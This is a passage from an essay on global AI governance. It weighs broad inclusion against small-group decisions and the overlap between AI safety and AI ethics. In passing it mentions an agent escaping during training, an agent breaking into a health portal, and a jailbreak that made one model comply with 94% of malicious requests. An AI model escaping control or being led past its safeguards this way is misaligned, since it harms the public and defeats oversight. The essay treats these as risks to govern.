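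### What the summits and the Geneva meeting produced

Another objection is that broad forums produce texts so general that nobody has to change anything. The AI summits seem to support this. In 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley declaration. By 2026, the New Delhi declaration had more than 90 signatories, including China and the United States, but Hickok and colleagues point out that its commitments were voluntary and that it included no way to track them.

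However, the Bletchley declaration was voluntary too, with less than a third as many signatories as the New Delhi declaration. The White House accord is unenforceable even though it has only seven parties. Small groups also write weak texts when their members don't want to bind themselves, so the number of signatories alone can't explain why the New Delhi declaration is weak.

A related worry is capture, where a powerful interest takes over a forum meant to serve everyone. Civil society had little access at Bletchley. In Paris it could join a steering committee and working groups, with varying effect, but organisers restricted access to the main summit. The New Delhi summit put civil society sessions on the official programme and let in the public, but civil society groups couldn't attend on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Hickok and colleagues, who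 ran a side event there for more than 400 people, liken the summits to trade shows.

Opponents of inclusion can reasonably complain that a summit can spend money and time on participation without making AI any safer. But most of those with real influence in New Delhi were governments and companies, which would also dominate a smaller meeting. Admitting fewer campaigners would not have reduced their influence.

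The Geneva Dialogue brought together delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. That is 84% of the UN's members, a big change from the major AI discussions in which 118 countries had no part. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that the United States stayed outside the process or at its edge.

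UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" that the meeting's co-chairs found. They are, roughly, that AI has great promise if people weigh its risks; that some countries lack the means to develop and govern it; that everyone should respect human rights and protect children; and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few people would likely object to these points, and none of them limits what a company may release.

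Some of this vagueness comes from the Dialogue's purpose. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as a place to exchange good practices and encourage common approaches, so nobody was negotiating a treaty. Aneja and Gupta accept that such a forum can bring people together but object that it has no authority to produce enforceable commitments. They think many harms are already documented well enough, and that another forum for discussing them adds little.

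The Geneva Graduate Institute's *The design of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) notes that military AI and domestic surveillance were off the agenda. Governments use AI for both, so state power probably explains their absence better than the number of campaigners does. The commentary also describes visa problems and overlapping events that split up participants. It calls the choice between universal membership and the efficiency of small clubs a false one, because AI governance needs both. But that need doesn't show that the two can be combined, and most of the commentary's suggestions are about running better conversations rather than reaching decisions faster.

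### Governments that want access more than caution

Even if a broad body could act quickly, its members might prefer faster access to AI over stricter safety. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects some of them. Nigeria's vice-president refused to surrender his country's technological future to "paranoia", and Argentina's president promised not to regulate before any harm had occurred. If such governments voted on a limit for frontier models, they might well choose a looser one than a committee of safety researchers would.

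Others wanted more control. Finland and Norway called for independent evaluation and testing before deployment, an appeal that 22 leaders supported at its launch. Pakistan took a middle position. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that same week that his country took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He worried that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control access to the technology.

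Pakistan returned to the subject at the Security Council on 24 November. Its representative asked for all states to take part in developing important technologies and for humans to keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). A government can want both a larger share of AI and stricter limits on its most dangerous uses.

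Excluding the Global South would still leave some governments that are not cautious about AI. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed AI's risks as a "hoax". His country hosts most of the leading laboratories. Adding more countries to a decision could make it more or less cautious than if the United States decided alone.

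Preferring access is sometimes reasonable, as with patients who would rather have imperfect leaflets than none. If they bear the risk and get the benefit, outsiders have little reason to overrule them. A model that could help someone start a pandemic is different, because people everywhere would share the risk.

When a risk is shared worldwide, a small group of countries is biased towards accepting it because much of the harm falls on people outside the group. Suppose a release would earn its home country $100 billion but cause an expected $1 trillion of harm, spread evenly over the world's population. A country with 4% of the world's people, about the share of the United States, would bear $40 billion of the harm and gain $60 billion overall, while the world would lose $900 billion. A government that cared only about its own citizens would approve the release, even if it had excellent scientists.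 This is a good reason to include other countries, provided that they recognise the risk.

### The case for and against a small club

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Sumaya Nur Adan set out the arguments on both sides in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*. She gives three reasons why rich countries prefer to meet without most others. Small, similar groups reach consensus more easily. Only a few countries produce the most advanced AI, so an agreement among them might remove most of the risk. Rules that begin in a small group can also spread. The European Union's privacy law did, and more than 130 countries came to support the OECD's minimum tax rate.

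The second of these is probably the best argument for leaving decisions on frontier AI to a small group. If an agent escapes during training, the countries that matter most are those that host the laboratory and its computers. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN scientific panel whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, agrees that a few companies and their host governments hold the power to slow or stop AI development.

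Adan replies that this advantage won't last, because AI gets cheaper and knowledge spreads. Her example is software for designing biological molecules, which needs comparatively little computing power and could help someone make a weapon. If one country lets people publish a dangerous version, bans elsewhere may achieve little. Suppose a hundred countries stay outside an agreement, and each has a 1% chance of hosting a tool that the members have banned. The chance that at least one hosts it is 63%, the same as the chance calculated earlier that a secret leaks when a hundred people know it. It therefore makes sense to bring many countries into the ban while sharing the secret with few people.

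Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* that national rules can't contain risks that cross borders. Their statistics give this limited support, since only 322 of the 11,079 cyber incidents they cite from the EU's cybersecurity agency, or about 3%, affected several member states. But the figure reflects where the victims were, and an attack on a single country can still come from abroad. The case for wide membership rests more on how easily people can copy software than on these counts.

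Adan also argues that countries may stay committed to rules they helped to write. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the Security Council that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had little part in shaping. Barbados's prime minister wants every state to have a chance to shape the rules. Neither said that her country would ignore rules written without it, but a government that thinks a rule protects someone else's market has little reason to spend money enforcing it.

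Resentment could even prevent countries from building safeguards. *ARCHES* considers systems that would watch for global threats, for example by monitoring factories around the world for signs of dangerous technology. Because the operators could abuse this power, governments would probably demand that a wide range of countries sit on the governing body. If they couldn't agree on who should be represented, they might never build the system. Limiting the body to a small club probably wouldn't solve this, because a country is unlikely to let foreign monitors into its factories if it has no say in what they do.

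Adan also warns that excluded countries may form rival groups. This has partly happened. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, about ten days after the Geneva meeting, and Pakistan became a founding member, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan backs inclusive AI Governance as Ishaq Dar attends WAIC 2026* (2026). Pakistan still takes part at the UN, so a country can join a second group without leaving the first. It would be more worrying if the groups adopted incompatible safety tests and a company could choose the easier test.

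Her other two arguments are that these countries have expertise others lack, such as experience labelling data, and that it is wrong to exclude most of the world from decisions that affect everyone. Orembo's account of deployment risks supports the first. The second is about justice and would hold even if governance by a small group were equally safe.

### Montreal and smaller agreements

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent for wide membership. Negotiators took about nine months to agree on it, and 24 countries and the European Community signed it on the first day. Every UN member has since joined, and the parties have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers.

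The treaty took effect before every country had joined. It needed only 11 ratifications, from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, so a small country couldn't hold it up, but a few large users together could. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply. China and India, which had stayed out at first, joined after richer countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help pay for the change. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join.

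Some civil society groups want a similar division of duties for AI. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) calls for "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that all countries share a duty but richer ones must do more. Under the Montreal Protocol, this principle helped bring in countries that could have replaced much of the production that others gave up.

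Adan contrasts inclusion with two failed agreements led by rich countries, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. She thinks that exclusion created mistrust among the countries left out. That may be so, but the decisive rejections came from participants. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012 by 478 votes to 39, after large public protests. Both cases suggest that surprising one's own citizens with a privately negotiated text is risky, but they are weaker evidence that negotiations need to include more countries.

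Small groups of countries have also done well. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, although they had discussed a ban for years. More than a hundred other countries later joined. France and China refused, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty still prevented most new fallout, because the countries that did most of the testing had signed. The result of a similar deal on AI would depend on how much harm one or two outsiders could do. They could do more harm than France and China did, because a single copy of a dangerous model could spread everywhere, while each nuclear test added only some fallout.

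The Montreal Protocol also addressed an easier problem than an AI treaty would. Companies could develop substitutes for the chemicals that worked just as well in refrigerators. There may be no safe substitute for a model that a government wants because it is more powerful than rivals' models. The protocol shows that a treaty can have both broad membership and strong rules, but not that an AI treaty would.

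### Acting first and answering later

In the earlier example of two rules, it is possible to have both speed and breadth. The specialists' rule could apply immediately, and the wider body's rule could replace it a year later. Over two years, this would prevent 18 months' worth of harm, more than either rule would alone.

The World Health Organization's director-general can declare an international health emergency after taking advice from a committee of experts, without waiting for the assembly of all member states. The temporary recommendations that follow lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them, and the assembly can review what happened. The process isn't always quick. In January 2020 the committee first met about the new coronavirus on the 22nd but was divided, and the director-general didn't declare an emergency until the 30th. The recommendations also aren't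 binding, so a similar body for AI would need more power to make a laboratory stop a training run.

Emergency powers need a rule for what happens when members cannot agree whether to renew or end them. If a pause on a dangerous model expires unless every member supports an extension, one government can allow its release. If the pause continues until every member agrees to lift it, one government can block the model indefinitely and perhaps demand favours in return. A reasonable compromise would be to continue a short pause automatically while reviewers examine the evidence, and to require a majority for anything longer.

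Another design gives a small technical body a mandate from a large membership. The Montreal Protocol has expert panels that regularly assess the science and the available substitutes. A two-thirds majority of the parties can then bind all of them to faster cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, provided it includes a majority of both developing and developed countries. Each group therefore has a veto, but no single country does. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a board of 35 members, a small fraction of its membership, which normally decides by vote. In 2006 the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Under a unanimity rule, any one of the three opponents could have blocked the report.

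Specialists mostly run such bodies, so supporters of expert governance could accept them. The wider membership adds control over the specialists' instructions and, ideally, over whether they keep their jobs.

The major powers show little sign of agreeing soon to a body of this type for AI. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), the United States opposed a global regulator at the September meeting, while China called for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, whom Stokel-Walker also interviewed, wants the UN to concentrate on problems that countries can't solve separately, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about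 them. Narrow aims give countries fewer reasons to object. In the veto calculation, raising each party's chance of approval from 95% to 99% would raise the chance that all thirty agree from 21% to 74%.

A shared incident system would also be a good place to try tiered access to secrets. If an agent got into a health portal, the portal's owner would need the technical details at once. A small team of inspectors would also need them to look for similar cases elsewhere. The public could learn immediately that an agent had got in and whose information was at risk, then learn how it got in once the owner had fixed the vulnerability.

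Officials might still use secrecy to hide embarrassing information rather than dangerous information, as happened with the legal advice about Robodebt. To make this harder, countries without laboratories of their own could appoint some of the inspectors, who would see everything but publish only their conclusions. Kenya would then not have to take a Californian company's word that it had fixed a fault, and nobody would have to send the details to 193 governments.

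## What safety and ethics each lose or gain if inclusion counts as safety

A health ministry could pay for a panel of Tigrinya-speaking patients from its safety budget or its ethics budget, and at first the panel would do the same work either way. The label matters later, when the ministry has to defend the panel's cost or justify closing it. Safety and ethics researchers both have reason to worry about counting inclusion as safety.

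### Money, party politics and safetywashing

Safety researchers may worry first about money. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing advanced models, has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its British counterpart has nearly $90 million. If each spent $3 million on patient panels and similar work, that would take a fifth of the American budget and about 3% of the British one.

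A wider field might also attract more money. But if the new subjects took 30% of an institute's budget, the total would have to grow by 43% to maintain funding for the original work. If the total grew by only 10%, that funding would fall by 23%.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the field may only get what it wants by building a base of supporters beyond the usual insiders. One reader objected in a comment there that unemployment is a problem of governance, not safety, and that putting the most affected people first makes no sense when extinction would affect everyone to the maximum. The point about extinction is a fair objection to giving one group priority on that risk, but a poor objection to inclusion in general, because everyone has a reason to want a say in a risk they share.

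Another reader feared that the article's strategies would make safety look like one more cause of the activist left, which would not persuade a right-wing administration. Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, also opposes building a popular constituency for safety. Some people he disagrees with think the public already cares about the subject, and others think lobbying elites has stopped working. But one can oppose a mass movement and still support participation in decisions, since a citizens' assembly, for example, doesn't need a movement behind it.

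Counting inclusion as safety carries a partisan risk, because the two sides in American politics already use words such as "bias" differently. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a draft clause for federal contracts that would let the government test AI systems for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". President Trump has also issued an order against "woke" AI in government. An ethics researcher who studies bias usually means unequal treatment of groups, while an official applying that order would look for political slant. A safety institute that took up bias would have to choose between these meanings, and one party would probably object.

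Companies could also exploit a broad definition. If paying translators and answering complaints count as safety work, a company can report higher safety spending without making any dangerous model safer. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* mentions concerns that companies could already use safety advocates' work as "safetywashing" while they build more powerful models. A narrow definition wouldn't prevent this, since Ren and colleagues found that some technical safety tests mostly measured general ability. Requiring the company to name the hazard and show that the harm had fallen would help more. That standard would exclude a web page about the company's values but could admit a patient panel.

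### When inclusion stops preventing accidents

People in AI ethics have the opposite worry. Suppose the patient panel finds ten dangerous mistranslations in its first year, two in its second and none in its third, because the software has improved. If the ministry set up the panel only to prevent harm, a careful official should close it and spend the money elsewhere. Clinics will probably rely more on the software as it improves, so patients would lose their say just as it became more important to their care.

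AISIG's *Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political*, an essay on an AI safety blog, offers a reason for inclusion that wouldn't lapse in this way. It uses the democratic theorist Robert Dahl's idea that everyone affected by a decision should have an equal opportunity to take part in making it. AI will affect almost everyone, but a few companies and governments control it, so most people lack an opportunity they are owed.

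The principle is hard to apply, though. Nearly everyone is affected by something a large AI company does, and an equal opportunity would give a tourist who uses the translation software once as much say as a patient who depends on it every month. People could be given influence in proportion to their stakes, but whoever measured the stakes would have a lot of power. Voting for a legislature that appoints the experts might also be enough opportunity, as with radiation limits.

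AISIG also argues that wider participation can help lawmakers deal with harms earlier. Having two reasons for the same policy is fine, but an institute whose legal purpose is to prevent harm can act only on the one about harm.

The safety label could also change what inclusion is for. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers tend to treat explanations of AI decisions as a way to hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety papers treat them as a way to prevent the failure. An explanation that helps an engineer find a bug may be useless to a woman appealing against a false accusation of fraud. Funders of safety work might well pay for the explanation the engineer needs and not the one she needs.

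### The renamed institutes

In return, ethics researchers might hope for a share of the funding and official standing that safety research receives. But the "safety" label may not help them much, since Britain and the United States both removed the word from the names of their AI institutes in 2025.

When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the British institute in 2023, he said it would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same press release, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, promised that the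 institute's work wouldn't change. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the team's priorities were the ones it had always had. These claims are consistent only if bias was in the institute's remit but was not a large part of its work.

Critics still thought that dropping the focus on bias was a loss. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was deeply concerned, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change disappointing, according to UKTN (2025).

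In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other parts of his department still dealt with bias, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That fund had opened in 2023 with up to £400,000, a tiny fraction of the institute's annual budget. But the comparison doesn't show how much funding bias research lost, because nobody knows what share of the institute's budget it would have received.

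The British institute's work since then has been broader than its new name suggests. Kyle's statement kept risks from "the models themselves" in scope, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of about £15 million. Its researchers have helped publish experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain on how well chatbots change political opinions. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have listed weaknesses the institute found in their models.

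The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. It didn't name any subject the office would stop covering, but it told the office to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also complained that others had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations". This counts against the idea that a narrow field is protected from party politics, since he was attacking measures taken in the name of security, not seats for affected communities.

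Carvao (2025) saw the American change as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw it as a new name for the same core mission.

The office's publications support both readings. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, compares three Chinese models with four American ones and includes ordinary safety testing. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In later assessments, NIST estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models and found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, blocked fewer sensitive questions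 about biology. But by March 2026, the focus areas NIST (2026) listed for CAISI included spreading AI through the American economy and tracking competition with China, which fits Carvao's reading better.

The DeepSeek evaluation also counted how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. The DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones. A later evaluation by NIST gave models a "CCP alignment score". So the American office does study political slant, at least when the slant favours a rival government. Supporters of inclusion can't assume that a safety institute that takes up a subject will define it as they do.

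The consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that advised the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, but kept a group on bias. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that this group will work with an intelligence research agency, partly to help analysts use language models. That work has little to do with whether a benefits system treats poor families fairly.

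It's hard to tell what effect the 2025 renamings had, because both governments changed their priorities at the same time. A better test of a new name's effect came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order kept the existing legal definition, according to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. CAISI became CAISSI, but the opening sentence of its mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost the same as in 2025. In November it invited public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. According to NIST, it has also published practices for handling incidents during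 training and testing.

Other decisions have affected the office far more than its names. In June 2026, officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House had already removed the office's new director after four days. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that three of the office's senior officials would move to the White House. According to Transformer, this happened because neither the government nor the companies have any legal duty to listen to the office. Supporters of inclusion would therefore gain much less from adding it to the office's remit than from giving somebody a legal duty to act.

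### Four ways to handle the divide

In their March 2026 paper, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four "modes of engagement", or ways AI safety and AI ethics can deal with their disagreements.

| Mode | What people do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | Attacks harden the division and put off newcomers |
| Disengagement | Avoid the disagreement, often in the name of neutrality | Caricatures survive and officials make ill-informed decisions |
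| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share meetings but keep separate agendas | Problems that involve both fields go unnoticed |
| Critical bridging | Set out the disagreements and work together where possible | Compromise can weaken governance or give companies cover |

They don't think confrontation is always bad, since it can expose whose evidence people take seriously. They are suspicious of coexistence, even though it sounds friendly. Suppose one team checks a medical chatbot for fairness by comparing its translations, while another tests whether it refuses dangerous requests. If its safeguards wrongly block a Tigrinya speaker's question about an overdose, each team may think the other is responsible for the problem.

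Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, particularly joint work on shared problems. To find these problems, they drew up detailed lists of the risks and remedies that each field studies. The ethics list has 60 risks and 79 remedies, and the safety list has 56 risks and 70 remedies. One of them went through the 3,550 papers in their study in random order and gave each up to three categories. They counted it as overlap when an ethics paper fitted a category from the safety list or a safety paper fitted one from the ethics list.

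They highlight seven areas of risk that both fields study, including systems nobody can interpret, unreliable tests and inadequate governance. The most striking overlap among the remedies is work on learning what people value and prefer. Researchers in both fields also think it is important to ask the people involved what a safe system would require. This gives inclusion at least a small place in technical safety.

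The overlap shows that the fields could work together on some subjects, but not that joint work would achieve more than separate work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't compare projects run in each of the four modes, so their preference for bridging is a reasonable but untested proposal. One person sorted all the papers, and someone else might have sorted them differently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out self-described "sociotechnical AI safety" research, where one would most expect to find inclusion. They also set aside funding and lobbying, although they say these may be the main causes of confrontation.

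### The same companies, the same power

A more political argument for cooperation dates from 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The argument is that discriminatory software and a machine beyond human control would both exist only because a company chose to build and release them, and that a small number of companies can make those choices with little oversight. On this view, limiting the companies' power is the remedy for either harm, and the two fields should form a coalition to do it.

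One attraction of this argument is that it doesn't depend on how intelligent AI will become. If current systems are stupid, companies are putting them in charge of decisions they can't handle, and if superintelligence is close, those companies are taking a much larger risk. Each field also has something to offer the other. Ethics researchers have studied corporate power for longer and have been better at deflating hype, while safety researchers bring urgency and some useful techniques. Supporters cite solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), where they think smaller coalitions held back development for a decade.

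The commenter at Transformer who objected to including unemployment rejects the idea behind this argument. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its overseers, which could happen however widely people share power. That seems right about the cause, but concentrated power could still affect the outcome, because a company that answers to nobody can ignore warnings that a regulator would act on.

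The two kinds of harm don't always have the same remedies either. Compulsory audits and legal liability would probably help with both. Competition law is more doubtful, since breaking up a large laboratory would reduce its power but might leave more companies racing to build the same dangerous model. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics papers discuss published model weights as part of accountability, while safety papers study how people might misuse them.

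A different reply is that coalitions make people less honest. Safety researchers might stop discussing a risk because their allies find it weird, and ethics researchers might do the same. But allies also bring knowledge, so the loss has to be weighed against the gain. The balance is probably better when the two groups work together on a particular law than on a general programme, because people who agree on an audit requirement can still disagree in public about extinction.

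Events in 2026 suggest that the argument also needs to account better for governments. Transformer describes the decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as the result of a struggle among people the president listened to, in which the office that had tested the models had little influence. A coalition that moved power from companies to the White House would not necessarily give affected people more power.

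### One field, joint projects or a shared regulator

AISIG comes closest to favouring a single field, because it treats democratic participation as part of making AI safe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition would also bring much of the work together, but it would not abolish ethics as a field. A full merger would make it less likely that a problem is missed because each team leaves it to the other. But safety and ethics would then share a budget and a reputation, so a partisan attack on fairness work could damage containment research.

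Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer two separate fields with joint projects. They suggest shared doctoral programmes, mixed teams of testers and common standards for reviewing papers, and mention the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as an early example. This arrangement also fits the shared-power argument, which supports forming a political coalition while continuing existing technical research. Joint projects are easy to start and stop, but they depend on goodwill, and nobody in them can impose a decision when the two fields' goals conflict.

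For example, a safety researcher might want to switch off Tigrinya translation until it passes a test, while an ethics researcher might object that patients would then have no translation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open how to resolve such conflicts. A regulator responsible for both safety and ethics could decide, and would have to give reasons.

The European Union has partly adopted this third arrangement. Its AI Act covers both discrimination by high-risk systems and large-scale dangers from the most capable models, though several authorities enforce it. Kyle's arrangement in Britain was looser, with security and bias in separate units of one department. That kept the specialists apart and made one minister responsible for both, but it also let the government remove bias from the institute's remit by issuing a press release.

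An arrangement that depends on one minister is especially risky for people who think they are owed a say. Parliament could give patients a legal right to be heard about the software their clinics use, while the safety institute funds panels wherever they find hazards. If the panels stopped finding any, the institute could close them without ending the right. Renaming the institute would not affect the right either, since a government would need Parliament to repeal it.
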